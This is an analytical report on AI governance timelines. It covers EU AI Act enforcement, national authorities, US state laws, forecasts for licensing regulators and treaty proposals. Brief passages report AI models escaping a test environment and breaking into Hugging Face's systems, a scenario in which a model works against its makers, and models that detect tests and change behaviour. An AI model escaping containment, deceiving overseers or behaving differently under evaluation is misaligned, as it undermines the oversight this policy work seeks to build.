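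The date of the first requests comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September instead and says that more than 30 companies received a request. Mätzler's date deserves more trust because his firm represents model makers in dealings with the office. He adds that companies whose models could cause large-scale harm, such as major cyberattacks, had to answer extra questions.

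*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that after requesting information, the EU AI Office can test a model itself, and can then require changes or take the model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November the office was still requesting information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. The office therefore counts as an unfinished case, more than 67 months after the proposal.

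The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, is a rough guide to how quickly the AI Office might act. The Commission made one company's promises legally binding 11 months after the law's main duties began, and issued its first fine after 27 months. At the same pace, the AI Office would reach its first binding commitments in July 2027 and issue its first fine in November 2028.

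### What the staff figures count

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to over 140, mostly because they count different things. *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) reported in May 2024 that the Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 people when it started work that June. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who wants a larger office, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that it had about 85 people six months after it started, about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act. The total passed 140 in about June 2026, two years late. Many of these people promote AI research, innovation or international cooperation and don't enforce anything.

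The figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and counts the unit that evaluates advanced models. But weeks earlier the Commission had told Parliament that its AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The New York Times reported about 40 for the same unit in September. The gap is too small to matter much, and may exist because a few people left in between or because the counts treat contractors differently.

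A more useful number is the 71 staff that Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, since these two units do most of the enforcement. According to the same article, the Commission expects about 40 more posts in them during 2027. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an expansion of 38 people, probably the same posts, but its wording could suggest they were about to start.

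Eight think tanks and dozens of experts signed an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary. Christoph traces the number to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which wanted 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone. It should therefore be compared with a current staff of somewhere between 36 and 71, rather than the office's total of 140. The current figure is a range because the compliance unit also works on other parts of the act. Growing from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030 would take 2.3 net hires a month, compared with about 1.4 a month since the office opened. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts in 2027, it will exceed the required pace that year.

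The EU AI Office has been slow to hire, for reasons that money alone won't fix. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000 with very low taxes, that recruits had to be EU citizens, and that officials felt pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two staff left for the British institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment 19 months later, in July 2026.

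Funding is also tight. When the Commission created the office in January 2024, it planned no extra funding from the EU's 2021–2027 budget, Euronews (2024) reported. Officials expected the office to need about 100 people, including 20 transferred from within the Commission.

### The national authorities

The AI Office enforces only part of the act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office covers general-purpose models, AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National competent authorities cover most other systems, such as recruitment software from a small company. Each member state had to name at least two by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority inspects products on sale and can fine their makers, and a notifying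 authority approves the organisations that certify risky products.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states by March 2026. In the latest full count, by the Future of Life Institute on 17 June 2026, nine states had named both authorities, 12 had named one or proposed a law, and six had named none. Governments had 12 months to name both, and two-thirds had not finished after 22. The median state will therefore overrun by at least 85%, well above HM Treasury's uplift for IT projects, although naming authorities required no equipment.

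The nine countries that finished all gave the work to existing bodies. Finland spread it across several inspectorates, and Cyprus gave it all to its communications commissioner. Spain instead set up a new AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the act was final, but the agency is still only partly ready because a draft law has yet to assign some of the work. Poland's plan for a new commission had passed only the lower house of its parliament. Using an existing body can be slow too. Germany chose its network regulator, but the law giving it the job was still before parliament in June.

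By contrast, all 27 states have listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the act, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. This was much easier, because governments only had to identify bodies already doing this work.

A government can name an authority before citizens can use it. The institute lists Denmark as finished because of a law that took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had named no national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. The article may refer only to the new transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, which the earlier law might not cover. Either way, a forecaster could check whether Denmark is ready by trying to file a complaint.

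The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices the EU's own institutions, shows how much work remains after a body is given AI duties. It received its duties in August 2024, without needing a separate national law. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026), its head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, told members of Parliament that over the following 19 months it had created a separate unit, moved officers into it, obtained funding for new recruits and surveyed the institutions' riskier AI systems. It was still finding out whether it had the skills to run a "sandbox", a supervised trial for new systems.

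### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying both in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which are delays of 16 and 12 months. If the new dates hold, the first high-risk duties will begin 79 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

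One explanation is that Europe wasn't ready. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards, the technical specifications that let them show that a product complies. The Commission's proposal tied the new dates to when those standards, and the bodies that check products, would be ready. Most member states also hadn't set up all their authorities. If the rules had started on time, companies in much of the EU would have had duties without an official method for meeting them or an inspector to check.

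The other explanation is pressure from business. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, warning that unclear rules threatened competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission declined a general pause then. Six days after the executives' letter, 52 organisations and experts wrote to oppose any delay (EDRi's *Open letter* (2025)). The Commission proposed the postponement four months later.

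Missing standards explain well which rules were delayed. The executives had also asked for relief from the duties on general-purpose models, but those duties began on time, with a code of practice ready for companies to follow. But missing standards don't explain why the Commission chose a delay of over a year instead of issuing temporary guidance or starting with light enforcement. Concerns about competitiveness probably made a long delay acceptable, and they may also explain why the rules for general-purpose models weren't delayed, since those rules mostly affect American companies. Forecasters should watch both causes, because finished standards would remove only one reason for another delay.

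### Three American states

American states have regulated AI faster than the EU, mainly by asking for less and using officials who were already in post.

| Law | Signed | In force | Enforcer | New body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Planned for Feb 2026, now Jan 2027 in a narrower form | Attorney general | No |
| California SB 53 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | Attorney general | No |
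| New York RAISE Act | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | Attorney general and financial regulator | Two new teams inside them |

Colorado's law resembles the EU's high-risk rules because it covers AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It has also been delayed. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The state attorney general's office was ready to enforce the law throughout, so a shortage of regulators can't explain the delay.

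California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. It took effect three months after the governor signed it. Unlike a stronger bill he vetoed in 2024, it does not create a board to oversee advanced models.

New York's law also requires safety plans and incident reports, and the state's preparations are the easiest to follow. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026. A week later, six weeks before the law takes effect, the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, named its incoming head and said hiring was under way. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation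 and $3 million for later ones. Developers pay for the oversight through fees, so the office doesn't have to wait for an annual budget as a federal agency would.

California and New York each took a little under two years from the first bill to a law in force. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and a state that approves releases needs many more technical staff than one that collects reports. In September two US senators proposed a new, permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

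### Having a power and being able to use it

The AI Office has been able to demand access to models since 2 August 2026. It will use that power well when its own staff can test a frontier model, decide what the result means and defend an order in court. This probably won't happen before the end of 2027, when the 40 new posts should be full. The scientific panel, whose 60 outside experts can warn the office about dangerous models, was due to start work in August 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). The Commission did not appoint its members until ten months later, shortly before enforcement began.

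Critics say the office has already fallen behind events. In July 2026, less than two weeks before the powers began, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that found it was unclear whether the act covered the breach, because the act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The newsletter also reports that Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, had called the Commission's working methods unsuited to such fast change. In November three think tanks urged EU leaders to use every step of the act, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their own models.

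Martino Lena (2026) makes a different complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She argues that companies still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, so the office enforces definitions it has little power over. She wants a public classification of these choices, which would make companies disclose them without dictating them.

The Commission replies that enforcement has started and is growing. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament in June that information requests, and access to models where necessary, would become mandatory in August. She also said the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping her staff. Since then she has promised to keep enforcing the rules and argued that the EU also needs international agreements, because incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints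 and whistleblowers, and says effective enforcement depends partly on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

The office sent its first requests within 22 days, which is fast for a regulator, and it followed up on the incidents. But if the law doesn't clearly cover testing before release, the office would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach even with 160 staff. Hiring more people won't fix that, and an amendment would go back through the process that took 39 months the first time.

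### A forecast for a licensing law

Suppose a government announces in December 2026 that it is drafting a law requiring companies to get a licence before releasing any AI model above a set level of capability. An existing regulator will administer the law. The milestone is the regulator's first binding decision, which means a refusal, a licence with conditions, an order or a fine. An unconditional approval doesn't count, because an unprepared regulator could issue one on its first day.

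**Passing the law.** Four laws behind regulators took 13 months (the US consumer finance bureau), 39 (the AI Act), 42 (the Digital Markets Unit) and 55 (Ofcom's online safety duties) to pass. Britain's law for a promised audit regulator was unfinished at 81 months, and its law for the AI Security Institute is unfinished at about 25. The Kaplan-Meier median for all six is 42 months. The closest cases by subject are the frontier-model laws in New York, which took 9 months from first bill to signature, and California, which took 20 including a vetoed attempt. Their geometric mean is 13 months. They deserve limited weight because reporting duties are much less contentious than licences. The formula for small classes, with k = 5, gives them a weight of two-sevenths, which lowers the median to 30 months.

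The AI Act took 24 months to bring the AI Office's powers over models into force. For the four non-AI regulators, this step took 7, 12, 17 and 32 months. The median of the five is 17 months.

The earlier regulators, including Ireland's privacy authority, took a median of 16 months from opening to issue a first order. The AI Office has been waiting only four months, so adding it as an unfinished case does not change the median.

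These three medians add up to 63 months, but long delays raise the total more than quick stages lower it. The table uses an independent lognormal distribution for the length of each stage. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 13 and 69 months for passing the law, 8 and 37 for bringing the powers into force, and 7 and 35 for the first decision.

| Milestone, if ministers don't drop the plan | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
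|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed | month 13 (Jan 2028) | month 30 (Jun 2029) | month 69 (Sep 2032) |
| Powers in force | month 27 (Mar 2029) | month 51 (Mar 2031) | month 96 (Dec 2034) |
| First binding decision | month 42 (Jun 2030) | month 70 (Oct 2032) | month 119 (Nov 2036) |

The four non-AI regulators' total times to a first order lead to a similar estimate. With the AI Office added as an unfinished case at 67 months, the Kaplan-Meier median is 78 months, but with so few cases that figure depends almost entirely on Ofcom. If anything, the table's range is too narrow, because companies will probably fight a law in court if it took years to pass.

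A licensing system would also change the order of the work. Companies would have to apply before releasing their next models, so the regulator would make decisions soon after opening, without having to find a violation first. But it would have to define the capability threshold, build the tests and hire the testers before it opened. Otherwise, it would have to block every release or approve them all. So the wait before opening would probably be longer than 17 months and the wait afterwards shorter than 16, with little change to the total.

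The plan may also fail to pass. Of the eight bills used here to estimate passing times, including the two state bills, two have not passed. Laplace's rule gives a 30% chance of failure, but abandoned bills are easy to miss, so 40% is more realistic. This lowers the chance of a binding decision by October 2032 to 30%, and that chance doesn't reach 50% until September 2035 (month 105).

A serious accident that halved the wait for the law would cut the median time for a surviving plan from 70 months to 54. The government could save more time by splitting the bill. Judging by California and New York, a short law on reporting and registration, enforced by existing officials, could take effect in about two years. Companies' reports would then help officials set the licensing threshold, and the regulator could start hiring testers before it had any licence applications to decide.

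## Test a governance plan against the timelines

Most plans for governing advanced AI include a trigger, such as a dangerous test result, an accident or a leaked memo, after which the planners expect the state to act. Planners can check whether a state could act soon enough by looking at how long past institutions took to set up.

### From a plan to a date

The check has five steps.

1. List what the state must be able to do for the plan to work, such as test a model, run it on secure computers, order a company to withdraw it, or inspect a foreign data centre.
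2. Mark the capacities that already work. A published test or an enforced order counts, but an announcement doesn't.
3. For the missing capacities, write down the milestones in order and find the longest chain, in which each step has to wait for the one before.
4. Give that chain a median and a spread taken from similar past cases.
5. Compare the result with the time available. This is the months of preparation before the trigger, plus the months between the trigger and the point at which a response comes too late.

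Suppose a plan requires a regulator to withdraw a model within six months of a test showing that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Several governments have testers, but few have a law that lets them withdraw a model for this reason. The four regulators outside AI took a median of 48 months from announcement to first binding order. If the logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of 0.4, about two-thirds of new regulators would take between 32 and 72 months.

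A government that announces its regulator on the day of the trigger has almost no chance of acting within six months. It would have to announce the regulator 42 months before the trigger for a 50% chance, and 74 months before for a 90% chance. Nobody knows the date of the trigger that far ahead, so planners have to either ask for the regulator now or find a faster way to act.

When several chains are about equally long, the longest one gives too early a date. If a plan needs a law, a team of testers and a secure data centre, and each has a median of 36 months and a spread of 0.4, the median for having all three is 50 months. This assumes the delays are independent. If a single cause, such as a late budget, could hold up all three, the median would be closer to 36.

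### Estimate how fast AI will improve

The AI timelines that matter for step five became much shorter in late 2026. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the most detailed forecast on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

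Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a report by METR, which tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. They calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast in which AI takes over its own development. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

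The group's methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date comes from rerunning the group's existing model and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. The latest comes from extending a trend in self-reported productivity gains. Several of the methods use data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

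Other forecasts are slower, though most are older. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, whose draft treaty appears below, cited independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

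The group's own forecasts have also moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, and three months later the group made the large revision. A planner should therefore use a wide range of dates for the AI forecast.

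### Compare the two waits

The calculation below uses illustrative inputs. The government's wait has a median of 48 months and a spread of 0.4, as for the regulators. The wait until AI outdoes top experts at nearly everything has a median of 24 months (December 2028) and a spread of 0.7. This gives AI about a two-thirds chance of reaching that level between December 2027 and December 2030. The chance by the end of 2027 is 19%, compared with the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, so this is a fairly slow timeline by that group's standards.

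If both waits follow lognormal curves, the chance that the government is ready first is

chance = Φ( ln(A/G) / √(a² + g² − 2ρag) )

Here A and G are the median waits for AI and the government, a and g are their spreads, and ρ is the correlation between the two waits. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the waits are independent, ρ is zero, so the top of the fraction is ln(24/48) = −0.69 and the bottom is √(0.49 + 0.16) = 0.81. Dividing gives −0.86, and Φ(−0.86) is about 20%, which is the chance that the government is ready before AI arrives. Cutting the government's median to 18 months would raise that chance to 64%.

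The same formula applies to the earlier forecasts for a safety institute, a computing facility and a licensing regulator. The next table assumes that ministers announce each one now and never cancel it.

| Government milestone | Median wait | AI median Jan 2028 | AI median Dec 2028 | AI median Jun 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New safety institute publishes a test | 14 months | 47% | 73% | 98% |
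| New safety institute has 30 technical staff | 27 months | 21% | 45% | 88% |
| 10,000-chip public cluster opens | 37 months | 10% | 30% | 82% |
| Licensing regulator makes a binding decision | 70 months | 2% | 9% | 55% |

Each percentage is the chance that the government reaches its milestone before AI reaches its own. A new safety institute can probably publish something in time unless the fastest forecast is right. Even if AI takes until 2033, a licensing regulator that starts from nothing has only a slightly better than 50% chance of being ready in time, and that falls to 33% after counting the 40% risk that the law never passes.

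The AI milestone is only a rough deadline. Models could help people make weapons long before AI outdoes experts at everything, and dangerous AI might arrive without causing an immediate disaster. A planner should choose a deadline based on the harm the plan is meant to prevent.

### The government in *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, officials respond to each new alarm within weeks. The leading company, OpenBrain, is fictional. The last two rows below come from the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings.

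| Month in 2027 | What happens | What the government does | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Officials agree that human-level AI is close | Requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models within two months | A defence contract |
| August | AI visibly dominates AI research | Plans how it could take rival firms' data centres | The Defense Production Act |
| October | A whistleblower leaks evidence that a model is working against its makers | Sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain | An existing contract, which officials expand |
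| November | A Chinese rival closes the gap | Has rival firms sell most of their computing to OpenBrain | The same act, and the rival chief executives' consent |
| December | The US and China fail to agree a slowdown | Requires location trackers and other controls on all chips | Technical work already under way |

The dates for the clearances, the committee and the sale of computing are more plausible than they look, because none of these steps needs a new law or agency. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic shows that officials can act within days when they think an existing power fits. According to a footnote in the scenario, taking data centres from unwilling companies would be a huge legal and political nightmare, so the November step takes a month only because the chief executives agree to it. If they sued, it could take much longer.

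The government's biggest weakness in the story is that it lacks people who can judge the evidence. OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers trying to understand a model that outperforms any of them. The committee hears their case for shutting the model down, and in the darker ending votes 6–4 to keep using it. The committee reaches its "led" milestone in weeks but has no testers of its own. Britain's institute can't help, because OpenBrain promised it access before deployment and counts only public release as deployment. A real institute with a similar agreement could close that gap now by asking for access to models that companies use internally.

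The chip controls are the least plausible item. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls built into chips to take two to five years to develop, and they think refitting existing chips could then take another one or two years. Superhuman AI could help the scenario's government shorten the research, but workers would still have to reach the chips.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as a forecast of what governments would do. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. If reality stays five months ahead of the scenario, the committee it places in October 2027 would form in May 2027. By December 2026 the White House had a task force and voluntary promises from companies, but no company had such a committee.

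### A government-led project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US would have some form of government project to build human-level AI. He expected the government's attitude to change as suddenly as it had in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. That comparison works well for funding, which Congress can approve within weeks, but less well for secure buildings, electricity and specialists with security clearances, which the project would also need. A project that started in January 2027 and took 37 months, as the Manhattan Project did, would succeed in February 2030.

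The US government could probably start a centralized AGI project without a new law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to do so through the Defense Production Act. It also notes that a commission on China called for a Manhattan-style AI programme in 2024. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts considered who would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. They gave a 34% chance to a project led by the US government, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. Since such a project probably won't happen, a governance plan that relies on one also needs a version for private development.

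### A treaty with a 120-day deadline

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed schedule for a state response. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require prior approval for runs above 10²². Each country would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and to move those clusters into monitored sites.

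An appendix sets the order of the search, starting with the largest clusters.

| Size of cluster, in H100 chips | Time it needs to break the training limit | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines are set so that inspectors find a cluster at about the time its owner could have finished one forbidden run on it. Few other proposals work out how long the state has to act. But the last row of the table contradicts the main text, which gives countries 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips.

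Big clusters are relatively easy to find because satellites can see their buildings and power lines. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to be tracking all clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement starts, so the day-1 deadline depends on years of earlier work. Setting up the proposed Coalition Technical Body would be harder. It would have seven divisions and a director-general, whom the US and China would have to choose by consensus. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve each monitored training run in writing. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can reach the monitoring threshold in a week, so inspectors might have to approve many small projects.

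Earlier treaties suggest how to build such a body in time. The US and the Soviet Union signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991 after nine years of negotiation, and it took effect in 1994. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect 51 months later. During those months a preparatory commission in The Hague set up the new inspectorate, and inspections began within about two months of the convention taking effect. An AI agreement could use the time between signature and entry into force in the same way. If leaders responded to a crisis by making the agreement take effect on signature, the 120 days would run while the technical body was still recruiting.

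Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign the full agreement, so they propose stages, beginning with joint declarations, data sharing and research on verification. These early stages need few new institutions, so they fit the timelines much more easily than the full agreement does.

### A bigger American testing centre

In mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed enlarging the Commerce Department's testing centre, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The proposed budget was $155–275 million for setup and $67–155 million a year for operations. The centre would warn the president directly about severe AI threats, hire 80 to 150 technical staff, and be fully operational by early 2027.

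| Phase | Planned work | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0–6 | Borrow classified computers, secure first funds, start buying a secure facility | Budget still about $10 million a year |
| Months 6–12 | Special hiring powers and a direct line to the National Security Council | No law yet, although a House committee has approved a bill |
| Months 12–18 | Start building the facility and recruit 80–150 technical staff | Due by now |
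| After month 18 | Full capacity | Due in early 2027 |

The plan stalled at the funding milestone, and hiring and construction depend on that funding. Even with the money, the hiring target would have been very hard to meet. Recruiting 80 to 150 specialists in six months means hiring 13 to 25 a month, while ARPA-H, the American health research agency, hired about four. If Congress provided the full budget in October 2027 and the centre hired at ARPA-H's rate, it would have 80 technical staff in June 2029 and 150 in late 2030.

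The secure computers could take longer still. The centre would need only 128 to 512 chips, but the memo calls for a facility that could resist attacks by hostile states. No existing data centre was secure enough, according to the memo. Building one would first require new research. Borrowing the Energy Department's classified computers, which the memo suggests as a first step, would be much faster, and officials could study at least some models on them while the permanent facility was being built.

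### Preparing for a crisis

Some preparedness plans have no deadline to test. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a way to list the capacities, the first step of the procedure. They wrote scenarios that were as varied as possible for four kinds of crisis (loss of control over AI, seizure of power, biological attack and cyberattack). They asked which government capacities each scenario called for, whether a competent government could improvise them in time, and whether anything else could do the same job.

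So far they have rated only 13 of 65 capacities, each at most twice, so the scores are preliminary. They judged that governments couldn't reliably improvise 12 of the 13. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 capacities at once, and missing any one could make the response fail. If 12 independent capacities were each 90% likely to be ready, the chance of having all of them would be 28%. The biological and cyber scenarios looked better because governments already have bodies that respond to outbreaks and hacking.

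The method does not specify triggers or dates, so a government that adopted it would know what to build but would still have to add the chain of milestones and a deadline for each capacity. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead body for each kind of crisis and check which companies, regulators and allies would help in one. Ministers can take both of these early steps with few resources and no new law, and doing so would remove the first delay in almost any response.

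### Shorten the wait or buy time

The formula depends only on the spreads, the correlation and the ratio of the two medians. Halving the government's wait therefore helps exactly as much as doubling the AI wait. In the illustrative case, either change raises the chance of being ready first from 20% to 50%.

The simplest way to gain time is to build capacity before the trigger. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the testing centre at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Scher and colleagues list cheaper preparations, including tracking AI chips, training people in verification, running trials with satellite images and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. These would be useful even if no treaty followed. But politicians may be reluctant to fund a body with nothing urgent to do, and its best staff may leave before it is needed.

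Legislators can also pass the powers in advance, to take effect when a defined finding triggers them. In the licensing forecast, the median wait for a law was 30 months. If the law already exists when ministers need the regulator, the 48 months fall to 18, which is where the 64% comes from. The law still takes time to pass, but that happens before the trigger, when less is at stake.

A power written years before it is used can become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that, each year, developers need only about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same ability. At that rate, four years after a law limited the computing used in training, a run just under the limit could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing when the limit was set. Legislators should therefore let the regulator change the limit. Under the draft treaty, the director-general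 could change it immediately in a dangerous situation, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China approved it.

Using existing agencies avoids most of the set-up. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that many of the parts already exist in the US, such as voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's centre. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that OpenAI would write recent state laws into federal law and then block the states from making their own. New York will have staff enforcing its law from January 2027. If Congress overrode state laws on the day it passed a federal one, there might be nobody to enforce either law until a federal team was ready. Congress could avoid this by letting the states enforce their own rules until the federal body reaches a stated milestone.

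Private auditors could expand testing faster than a government could by hiring its own testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to companies, so that companies could no longer choose their own. But the clearinghouse would need a law, staff and accreditation rules, and the auditors would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the government. It is a good way to expand testing over several years, but it can't supply many independent auditors by the end of December, when the six companies in the White House accord have promised to name theirs.

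The remaining option is to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. A pause by the US alone would gain less time, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Moving the AI median from 24 to 30 months raises the government's chance from 20% to only 28%, but if the law already exists, the chance rises to 74%. A pause therefore helps a government more if it has prepared. The AI Futures Project's later plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on governments to carry it out, and Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast that the scenario assumes the government follows its recommendations.

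### Why the test might mislead

Early institutions may prepare for the wrong problem. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, pandemic flu was at the top of Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but planners had not expected people without symptoms to spread a virus, as happened with Covid. In the US, 12 of the 15 official disaster scenarios from the 2000s were about terrorism, which skewed the government's list of capacities. These examples are good reasons to avoid building a large institution for one threat, but weaker reasons to wait, because many capacities are useful in several kinds of crisis.

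The pilot ratings from Mengesha and colleagues support part of this. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every way of setting priorities. But mobilising institutions was rated able to stop a crisis outright in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting a model's deployment. Governments therefore also need some specific powers, including a few that most crises won't call for.

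A crisis might also shorten the delays. Emergencies have tended to halve the 30-month wait for a law, which would cut the regulator's median from 48 months to 33 and raise its chance of being ready first to 35%. But a plan that relies on this needs a crisis serious enough to make legislators act and mild enough to leave time for the rest of the work, and part of the 24 months will have passed before the crisis arrives.

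AI could speed up government by helping officials draft rules, read consultation responses and test other models, so a small team might do the work of a large one. Some waits would shrink very little, because legislators would still have to agree, courts to hear companies' objections, and electricians to connect data centres. Politics and law took up much of the time needed to set up the four regulators, so the gains may be greatest for safety institutes, which were already the fastest to set up.

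Fast AI progress would probably also make governments move faster, because the tools would help and ministers would be alarmed. If the medians stay the same, this link makes a government that is behind less likely to finish first. With a correlation of 0.5, its chance falls from 20% to about 13%. Such a government finishes first mostly when AI turns out slow and its own work turns out fast, and the correlation makes that combination rarer. For a government that is ahead, with a median of 18 months, the correlation raises the chance slightly, from 64% to 68%. AI tools help a government that is behind only if they shorten its median wait by a larger proportion than they shorten the wait for AI.

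Finally, an institution that can oversee today's models may not be able to oversee later ones. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight works only while the overseer can evaluate the system. Recent models can detect some tests and change their behaviour, and he doubts that full access to their internal workings solves the problem. His ratings are one person's judgement of six cases, and he says they can't separate the effect of stronger AI from that of weaker institutions. Still, a safety institute that can examine the models of 2027 may fail with those of 2029, so a plan should state which models the testers must be able to assess. Planners should compare the plan with the timelines again whenever a new generation of models appears.
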